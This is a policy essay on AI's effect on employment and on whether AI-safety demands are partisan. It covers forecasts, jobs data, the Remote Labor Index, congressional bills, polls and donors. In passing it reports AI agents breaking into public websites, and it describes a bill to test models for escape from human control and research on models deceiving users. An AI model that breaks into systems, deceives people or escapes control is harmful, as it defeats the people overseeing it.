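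Amodei sounded different in May, when he invoked the Jevons paradox on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, according to Fortune (2026). The paradox comes from the steam age, when engines that used coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. Amodei reasoned that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's time, and the worker produces ten times as much.

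Three weeks later, Sam Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about the economic effects of AI. Rogelberg reports that Altman had expected more entry-level office jobs to have disappeared by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He added that the risk might still materialise.

In early June, Sacks wrote in a post that Ma quotes that both men had "begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss", but that the damage to public trust was done. At the end of the month, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) described a softer tone across the industry and noted rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon go public.

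That account fits Altman better than Amodei, who had hardened his position again in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei sees a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", which he says may be an intrinsic property of the technology. He adds in a footnote that AI may advance too fast for the Jevons paradox to protect workers. He had not withdrawn his warning, but he no longer gave a figure or a date.

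The policy framework Anthropic published with the essay prepares for unemployment of roughly 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level (Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*). This is a sensible way to plan, but it covers almost every outcome, so no jobs report could prove it wrong.

In late November, Puri (2026) again attributed a five-year warning to Amodei in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. If Amodei now counts from late 2026, the deadline has moved from 2030 to 2031. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, he said in early December that employment risks could affect how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, and he opposed a unilateral pause by the industry.

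### The labour market in late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4%, while the labour force shrank by 178,000. The official rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it leaves out a graduate who gives up and goes back to university.

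A change of 6,000 is far smaller than the survey's margin of error. The average gain over three months was 47,000 jobs. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that this was enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero. Slow job growth therefore has at least one explanation unrelated to AI.

Unemployment was about 4.2% at the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, so the one-year version was wrong. It is too early to judge the five-year version. There is no mass unemployment now, but the overall rate could be low even if a small group of workers were being harmed.

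Layoff counts are a poor way to find that damage. Employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported by the Miami Herald. That is less than 1% of the number of people now unemployed. Some companies probably blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice called "AI washing", while others may keep quiet about automation to avoid bad publicity. Layoff counts also leave out the people companies decided not to hire.

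### Studies of exposed workers

The best-known evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers, to compare age groups in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. After adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, it found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed.

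The adjustment rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that young programmers happened to work for struggling companies. But many firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and the adjustment does not rule out that they have since cut back on beginning programmers in particular.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, found that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in other industries.

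The job postings are better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million missing jobs because they allow a comparison between industries. White-collar employment began to fall only months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it and interest rates had just risen steeply. The researchers name interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

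By contrast, the Yale Budget Lab used the government's monthly household survey to look for changes across the whole workforce. For jobs with high exposure to AI, it examined how fast the mix of occupations was changing and how long people stayed unemployed. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab found no significant differences between the release of ChatGPT and March 2026.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July. He found that unemployment had not worsened, relative to other workers, among those whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate, but that firms had been hiring fewer young people in highly exposed roles over the past year. Lichtenberg also quotes a prediction from McCrory that, unlike Anthropic's scenarios, can be checked at a known date. McCrory predicted that unemployment would not be noticeably higher in a year, "at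 least not because of AI".

These results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring beginners does not make its existing staff unemployed. A household survey of all ages could easily miss the effect found in the payroll records. Most likely, AI has made it harder for some young people to get their first office job and has so far had little effect on everyone else's employment.

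Executives' accounts also suggest a small effect. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper based on an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI. On average, executives reported close to zero net effect on employment over three years. That average may combine gains at some firms with losses at others, and more than 40% of the firms expected one or the other.

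### Growth, productivity and labour's share

Building data centres adds to economic output whether or not anyone later uses them to replace workers, so fast growth during a construction boom is weak evidence of automation.

Productivity is more informative, because it should have grown faster if AI had replaced workers en masse without a slump. According to Orrell, Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that productivity across the economy had not grown any faster in the AI era, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. The executives in the National Bureau of Economic Research survey credited AI with only 0.2 percentage points of yearly productivity growth so far, though they expected 0.6 points a year over the next three years. Such estimates depend on the executives' judgement, because statisticians cannot separate AI's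 contribution from those of other equipment, better management or the loss of less productive jobs.

The evidence on inequality is more worrying, but the trend began before chatbots. Labour's share of income has gradually fallen since about 2000, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and market concentration.

Labour's share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than the money value of what workers produce in an hour. Suppose that in one year productivity rises by 2%, prices by 3% and pay by 3%. An hour's output is then worth about 5% more, so a labour share of 50% would drop to about 49%, even if nobody lost a job. According to Money Tracker Daily, average hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, before adjusting for inflation. Labour's share would have fallen if the value of an hour's output rose by more than that.

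AI may have added to the decline in recent years by raising technology companies' profits. Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. The long decline supports the warning that owners are gaining on workers, but it does not show that AI is the cause.

### The Remote Labor Index

Labour statistics describe what has already happened. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, measures whether AI systems could do paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals had spent over 6,000 hours on them in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work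 is at least as good as the professional's.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240 (Center for AI Safety). *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026 (Center for AI Safety). With only 240 projects, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points, but the increase is too large to be chance. Part of it came from better software tools and larger budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the best achievable score is probably higher now.

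Fable 5's score of 15.8% is a success rate on projects, not the share of freelancers that AI could replace. The projects are worth about $600 each on average, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per attempt. A client who paid the full $150 every time and got usable work from 15.8% of attempts would spend about $950 per success, plus the cost of checking the failures. A client who gave the agent only the kinds of work it does well would pay much less. Companies may therefore automate certain tasks quickly and leave most jobs in place.

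Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that such projects are well defined and self-contained, while most jobs are not. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. At that level, somebody else would still have to finish the work.

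AI's ability to do office work is rising very fast, but its effect on total employment is small. Optimists can argue that firms adapt slowly and find new work for people. Nothing in the November jobs report refutes the pessimists' argument that the losses will come once AI agents are reliable enough.

### Wrong forecasts and bad faith

A forecaster who honestly gives an event a 20% chance should expect it not to happen four times out of five. Ten unrelated forecasts at 20% would all fail about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>), so even a long run of failures would be unremarkable. At 50% each, all ten would fail only about once in a thousand tries, so ten failures would suggest poor judgement or dishonesty. Amodei gave no probability in May 2025, so nobody can say how badly he did, and he deserves criticism for that vagueness.

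Altman's explanation is consistent with an honest mistake. He says his team predicted the technology correctly but misjudged its effect on office work. Someone who builds AI systems may know how fast the systems are improving but have little idea how long an insurance company takes to reorganise a department.

Bad faith would be more likely if a forecaster's errors always favoured their cause, if they kept moving deadlines without admitting it, if their private forecasts were milder than their public ones, or if their forecasts changed with the audience while the evidence stayed the same. Amodei's record partly fits the last of these. In May he offered a reassuring theory at a press briefing on financial services, then in June he wrote in a policy essay that it might fail. But his company's head of economics publicly contradicted him, which a company running a coordinated scare campaign would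 presumably have prevented.

Even if Amodei had exaggerated, his motive could have been commercial. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, quotes the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. A company that wants investors to believe it can do much of that work has reason to talk up its effect on jobs. It also has reason to play down the resulting suffering to customers and voters, and neither incentive has much to do with redistribution.

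The charge that safety organisations exaggerate fits some of their statements but not others. The Alliance for Secure AI's claim that AI is already destabilising the job market goes beyond the evidence, because the damage found so far is mostly limited to young applicants in certain occupations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, by contrast, cited a forecast of net job gains.

The Center for AI Safety passed up a chance to exaggerate the threat to jobs. It built an automated judge to replace the human judges on the Remote Labor Index, but the automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.3%. The centre published the comparison, explained why the automated judge passed too many projects, and kept the human score.

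## Checking which parties support the measures

If a demand is partisan, the sponsors of the bills, the legislators who vote for them and the supporters in opinion polls should come mostly from one party. Sponsors and votes are easy to check because Congress publishes who sponsored each bill and how each member voted in recorded votes.

A measure can win support from both parties and still be left-wing in content. In 1969 President Nixon, a Republican, proposed a guaranteed minimum income for poor families with children, which would have transferred money from taxpayers to the poor. The House passed it the following year with votes from both parties. A measure can also have sponsors from only one party for reasons unrelated to its content. A senator may have asked only the colleagues she knew, or members of the president's party may like the idea but not want to cross him. Party support is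 therefore weak evidence about what a measure contains, and better evidence about whether it serves one camp. Each kind of measure also needs a separate check, since a party that supports collecting job statistics may well reject a tax.

### Measuring job losses

The Hawley-Warner bill on reporting AI-related layoffs has one sponsor from each party. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) took it as a sign that both sides worry about jobs even while the Trump administration champions AI. In the statement Sen. Warner's office published, Hawley said AI was "already replacing American workers" and that experts thought it could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. That range is Amodei's, though Hawley attributed it to experts rather than to one executive. Hawley, a Republican, therefore made a more alarming claim about jobs than Americans for Responsible Innovation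 had.

The bill has only two sponsors and is far from becoming law. According to the official record of U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 5 November 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A similar bill has wider support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) names two other Republican senators and two Democratic senators who back it. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Department of Labor and encourage companies to share data voluntarily. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a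 mass layoff. This requirement is less demanding than the quarterly reports Hawley and Warner want, which may be why more Republicans support the bill.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that works on AI risk, counted six bills on AI and the labour market between mid-March 2025 and mid-March 2026. Its paper *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* describes the bills' two priorities as better data and support for training. The Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked the White House for measurement and retraining in 2025, so critics can't easily call those requests partisan.

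Measures can be popular with both parties and still be flawed. GovAI questions whether employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A firm that loses a big customer, buys an AI system and lays off a hundred people in the same quarter may not know which event caused the layoffs. GovAI also doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits for training could grow fast enough if AI displaced workers quickly.

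Retraining looks less bipartisan when someone has to pay for it. In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that would tax the AI industry to pay for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) lists endorsements from people such as the president of the American Federation of Teachers, who calls the levy a "Big Tech tax", the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, and former officials of Democratic administrations. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters union, who spoke at the 2024 Republican convention, comes closest to being an exception. Kelly's office chose which endorsements to publish, so the list is better evidence of whom he wanted to impress than of who would vote for the bill.

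### The risk evaluation bill

Bundling means combining demands about jobs or wealth with demands about catastrophe in one statement, bill or campaign. One of the clearest examples is a bill that Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, in September 2025, though critics treat bundling as a habit of the left.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as escape from human control. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training). A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

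The bill mentions jobs in several places. Its opening section lists "healthy labor and other markets" with national security and public safety among the things AI puts at risk. The plan for permanent oversight must assess whether the tested systems could threaten competition, "including in labor markets". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the "adverse AI incidents" the programme would look for could include a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. In statements that Capitol Releases reproduced, one sponsor, Hawley, said "labor protections" must not take a back seat to AI, and the other, Blumenthal, wanted a federal body to watch for threats to labour markets.

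The references to labour would have little effect on workers. The bill gives them no money or new rights, and it is hard to see how the department could carry out the test. Engineers can check in a laboratory whether a model helps somebody build a weapon or can do an accountant's tasks, but not whether it would lower accountants' wages, because that depends on how thousands of employers use it.

Under the bill, the department would also develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Hawley, a Republican, was therefore asking officials to study state ownership of AI nine months before Sanders introduced his public fund. Their purposes differ, since Hawley's bill mentions nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage a dangerous technology, while Sanders also wants to share the profits.

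The bill has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had led the attempt to block state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote a year later, after AI agents had broken into public websites and AI company employees had warned of existential risk. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they called industry-led evaluations "not enough". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, responded to the wider outcry by saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

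Senators told Stanciuc (2026) that none of the main bills was advancing (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump preferred a voluntary commitment that AI executives had signed at the White House, and he called it "morally binding".

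Hawley is the lead Republican on both the reporting bill and the evaluation bill, so their bipartisan support depends heavily on him. At a Senate hearing on 30 September he called for new regulation, but most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee sounded more like the president. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Roll Call described Hawley as at odds with much of his party.

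He is not alone in supporting safety measures, though. Solender lists a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require a "kill switch", and a broader bill on advanced AI by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had his own kill-switch bill. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, writes that Democrats generally favour stricter regulation than Republicans, with wide disagreement inside each party. Safety rules would therefore pass more easily under Democrats, but that difference does not make them a Democratic project.

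### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the Republican budget bill. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The count exaggerates how far the senators agreed. Blackburn had earlier accepted a deal with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes how that deal collapsed during the night. Once the moratorium was sure to lose, its supporters gained little by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Opinion was probably much more evenly divided than the vote,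 though a sizeable group of Republicans must have opposed the moratorium for the deal to fail.

Jobs were not the main reason either. Cantwell spoke of state laws against robocalls and deepfakes and of rules for self-driving cars. Blackburn feared that technology companies would "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*. Of those three groups, only creators have much to do with work, and her state's music industry had already won a law in 2024 that protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. The vote is good evidence that resistance to federal preemption crosses party lines, but it gives no evidence about whether support for a basic income does too.

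Cruz nonetheless blamed the left. He said the moratorium's opponents included China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted states to mandate "woke AI". Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it. Some left-wing groups did lobby against the moratorium, but 52 of the Senate's 53 Republicans voted to remove it, so Cruz's description omits about half of the opposition.

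Gage calls the alliance a "horseshoe", with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders at one end and Bannon, Greene, Hawley and Rand Paul at the other. They have little in common besides their opponent. Paul, a libertarian, could oppose preemption to keep the federal government out of the states' business, while Warren could oppose it because only the states were passing strict rules. In December 2025, Trump tried again with an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

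### Half of the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's public fund is the most left-wing measure in the dispute. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill to give the public 50% of the largest American AI companies. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a figure that implies the companies are worth about $14 trillion together.

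The government would collect the shares through a one-time tax that companies pay in stock instead of cash. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. New companies would owe it when they reached that level, according to Newsday. Because a company would lose half its stock once it passed the threshold but none before, firms near it would have a strong reason to stay small, split up or move abroad.

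Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* explains that the fund would make yearly payments to Americans. If it paid out 4% of $7 trillion, or $280 billion, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $820 a year. That is a little less than the $1,000 Alaska paid its residents in 2025, and it would not replace a salary. But the payments could grow if AI companies became more profitable by replacing workers, which is when people would need the money most.

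In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the wealth AI creates should benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. That argument doesn't depend on AI destroying jobs or escaping control. He also warns about jobs, privacy and mental health, and wants the government to use its shares to block harmful decisions. The bill is openly redistributive, so it is a poor example of a hidden agenda.

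Four days after Sanders made his case in the *New York Times*, Trump also showed interest in public stakes. He told reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. Ma cites a report by the news site NOTUS that officials had discussed with AI executives whether companies might hand over shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for households. Sam Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. Trump's government had set a precedent in August 2025, when it took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel.

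Sanders wants to restrain the companies, so he would take half of their shares by law and use the votes that come with them. Trump wants the public to accept the companies, and he was talking about an unspecified amount that they would agree to give. Even so, both plans would make citizens part-owners of private firms, and if we judged the plans only by who supports them, we would have to call Trump's right-wing.

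Sacks objected to state ownership in general, writing that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency, which is electronic cash that the government issues and could track, should fear a central government AI even more. He thought officials could use it to rewrite history, watch everyone and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, and he expected conservatives to be the victims.

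This is a serious objection to government control, and it resembles the warning by Kulveit and colleagues about people who depend on the state for their income. It is a weaker objection to dividends. A fund with non-voting shares could pay households the same amount without giving officials any say over what a model tells its users, but it would also lack the protection against harmful decisions that Sanders wants. Sacks admitted that the Sanders plan appealed even to conservatives, and blamed AI executives for frightening them.

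| Measure | Kind | Sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, 2025 | Measurement | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Sent to committee |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act, 2025 | Measurement | Banks, Husted, Marshall (R); Hickenlooper, Hassan (D) | Subcommittee hearing |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Oversight, with wording on labour | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sent to committee |
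| Amendment against the moratorium, 2025 | State powers | Blackburn, Collins (R); Cantwell, Markey (D) | Passed 99–1 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act, 2026 | Retraining and income support, paid for by a tax on the industry | Kelly (D) | Introduced |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, 2026 | Public ownership | Sanders (independent) | Introduced |

Measures that would transfer more money have less bipartisan sponsorship. Critics are right that the members of Congress who back taxing or taking from AI companies to pay workers are mostly Democrats and Sanders. The safety organisations themselves asked the White House for the kinds of measures at the top of the table.

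### Conservatives for and against protecting work

National conservatives put nation, family and religion ahead of free markets, and some of them are as worried about AI and jobs as unions are. Bannon, who also signed the superintelligence statement, told Axios in May 2025 that AI would gut the administrative, managerial and technical jobs that people under 30 depend on. In September 2025, Hawley spoke about AI unemployment at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where Senator Banks was also a speaker.

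Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who calls himself a conservative, gave a fuller version of the argument at the conference and posted the text as geoffreymiller (2025), *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. He told the audience that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who multiply without limit, never assimilate and take people's jobs.

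Miller replies to optimists like Andreessen that growth will create billions of new jobs, but that other AI systems will fill them. If an AI can learn any task at least as well as a person, it can also learn the new tasks, and faster, so retraining does not help. The conclusion follows if such systems exist and cost less than a worker, but not for systems that still fail at part of the work or for jobs in which customers insist on a human.

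Miller wants to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere and mentions a basic income only as a threat, which is the opposite of what Sacks would lead one to expect. He says AI executives plan to support everyone through an enormous welfare state, which he thinks might cost $20 trillion a year, about two-thirds of what the American economy produced in 2025. He doubts that the companies would keep paying for it. Even if they did, he argues, husbands would stop being breadwinners and every child would become a ward of the state.

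So people like Miller and people like Sanders can agree that AI endangers workers but disagree completely about what to do. Sanders would give the public a share of the earnings from AI. Miller thinks payments cannot make up for losing work, because he considers work part of a person's dignity. In its supplement to the Pro-Human declaration, the AFL-CIO made nearly the same point about dignity but also called for stronger unions.

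Free-market conservatives reject both the claim that AI is causing broad job losses and laws to protect jobs from it. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told Banks's subcommittee in July 2026 that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". She added that some of the slowdown in hiring young workers may have begun before the major generative models came out. If so, a law to protect jobs from AI would address the wrong cause. It would also raise costs for firms that use AI well and might otherwise have expanded and hired.

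She still wanted better data, including surveys that link a firm's use of AI to its hiring and wages. Free-marketeers have good reason to want this, since reliable figures are the best defence against a panic. Opponents mostly object to who would bear the cost and worry that a reporting rule would lead to heavier regulation.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, isn't against all AI legislation either. Londono (2026) warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress are inclined toward heavy-handed regulation, but expects the threat of a presidential veto to leave room for light rules that address "core concerns". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any law before 2029 will probably need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

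People on the right disagree partly about facts, such as whether new jobs will go to people rather than AI, and partly about whether work is valuable apart from the income. Better statistics could narrow the factual disagreement but would do little to settle the one about the value of work. A libertarian who sees a job as a means of getting goods and a traditionalist who sees it as a man's place in his family can read the same unemployment figures and want different laws.

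### Opinion by party

Polls can show whether politicians' views differ from those of the people who vote for them. They need careful reading, because fear of job loss, support for regulation and support for redistribution are separate attitudes.

General worry about AI hardly differs by party. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The question was about AI in general, so it is only a rough guide to opinion on jobs. In Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a share too large to come from one party alone.

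The 2024 survey also asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Overall, 58% chose not far enough, including majorities in both parties, and 21% chose too far. Republican voters were therefore closer to Hawley than to most Republican senators. But "regulating" can mean anything from labeling deepfakes to banning superintelligence, so someone who wants more regulation in general may still dislike every bill in Congress.

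Redistribution divides the parties sharply. In the summer of 2020 Pew asked 11,001 adults whether the federal government should pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month. 66% of Democrats were in favour and 78% of Republicans were against. The poll is old, and the question did not mention AI. People who had just lost their jobs to a machine might answer differently. Still, the parties differed by more than 40 percentage points, compared with one point on worry about AI, and the polls' dates and wording probably can't explain all of that difference.

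Opinion on data centres is a useful comparison because it is recent and concerns something people can see. Gage cites an Annenberg survey of 1,320 people from June and July 2026, in which 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one. She also reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose a nearby facility. Those figures probably come from a different poll, since both are above 61%. Much of this opposition is about electricity bills, so it should not be counted as fear of unemployment, let alone as demand for a basic income.

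A group that warns about lost jobs is therefore expressing a worry that people in both parties share. If it also proposes a basic income, it is backing a policy that most Republicans opposed when Pew last asked about it. Critics who call the worry itself left-wing are confusing it with the proposed remedy.

### Left-wing by whose standard?

Americans judge these policies by what is usual in America, but several of them seem ordinary in other countries. In Germany, a 1976 law lets employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers elect half of the supervisory board, although shareholders can effectively choose the chair, who breaks ties. When Senator Warren proposed in 2018 that workers elect 40% of the directors of large American companies, opponents on the right called it socialism.

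German law also deals with AI directly. In 2021 the government of Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, strengthened works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a firm. An employer must tell the council about plans to use AI, and a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Merkel governed with the Social Democrats, who had pushed for the law, so it was partly a coalition bargain. But her party voted for it, and hardly anyone took it as a sign that German conservatives had moved left. In Washington, people see a similar demand from the AFL-CIO as a union demand, and they come to associate safety groups that sign a letter asking for worker protection with unions.

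Whether public ownership counts as left-wing also depends on the baseline. The Norwegian state owns 67% of the energy company Equinor, a larger share than Sanders wants in OpenAI, and the Conservative-led government of 2013 to 2021 kept control of it. But Norway founded the company itself in 1972 and later sold part of it to investors, whereas Sanders would take half of OpenAI's stock from people who already own it. A Norwegian conservative could accept a state oil company and still consider Sanders's plan confiscation.

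## Weighing donors, staff and election spending

The people who pay to promote a moderate policy can still want one party to win. Critics of AI safety organisations therefore point to donors' politics, staff careers and campaign money. Most of the facts they cite are accurate, but some are much stronger evidence of a partisan agenda than others.

### The donors on Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media, has spent years mapping the hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that warn about AI. According to Roytburg, she traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism. She names Moskovitz, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed. She puts their combined giving at more than $1 billion,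 with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) by far the largest source.

The total is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's grants alone would make up about half of it. But it includes money for studying existential risk as well as for warning about it. Sacks called it "propaganda money", which is a poor description of a grant to a laboratory that tests whether models deceive their users. Finding the cost of a publicity campaign would require separating the advocacy and media grants from the technical research.

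Groups can also share a donor without following a common plan. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down", while Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, called it fragmented. Weiss-Blatt does not need to prove coordination, because a donor who decides which groups survive can shape a field without giving orders. The largest donor's politics are therefore a fair subject.

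Moskovitz is a Democratic donor who gave more than $20 million to help the party in each of the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. But he was supporting Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden, whom the party's left had opposed in the primaries, so calling him a "hardcore leftist" goes too far. Sacks has a better argument in Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, which came to more than $130 million before it handed that work to a separate organisation in 2021. Those grants are evidence that the funder openly supported a progressive cause, but weaker evidence that it used AI to support another one secretly.

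The other donors on the map are harder to assign to an American party. Tallinn is Estonian and Buterin is Canadian, and American law bars foreigners from giving to candidates unless they are permanent residents. Bankman-Fried gave tens of millions of dollars to Democrats, but after his exchange, FTX, failed, he said in an interview that he had given Republicans about as much through channels that hid his name. FTX went bankrupt a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so he could have funded little of the advocacy that followed.

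Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders "across the political spectrum" agreed. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, reveals more about its aims in its advice to other donors. It argues that policy groups need more varied funders, and that right-of-centre groups benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders". It evidently knows that its own money looks left-wing to some people. On balance, the advice counts slightly against a partisan aim, because a funder that wanted only the left to win would have no reason to want more money for right-of-centre groups. A critic could still read it as advice on how to disguise such an aim.

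By September 2026 some critics had shifted their attention from Moskovitz to Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration was also attacking effective altruism that month for promoting "doom", and that its opponents called the attack a distraction from growing public concern.

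Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. People who funded warnings about AI therefore also owned part of a company that might gain from the resulting rules. This conflict of interest supports the complaint about regulatory capture, but it is much weaker evidence that the donors were serving a political party.

### Former Biden officials at Anthropic

Sacks is right that Anthropic hired people from the Biden administration. In 2025 it hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at the National Security Council. But almost anyone leaving a senior government job on AI that year had worked for Biden, because his administration had just ended. A company that wanted such experience but had no party preference would probably have hired some of the same people.

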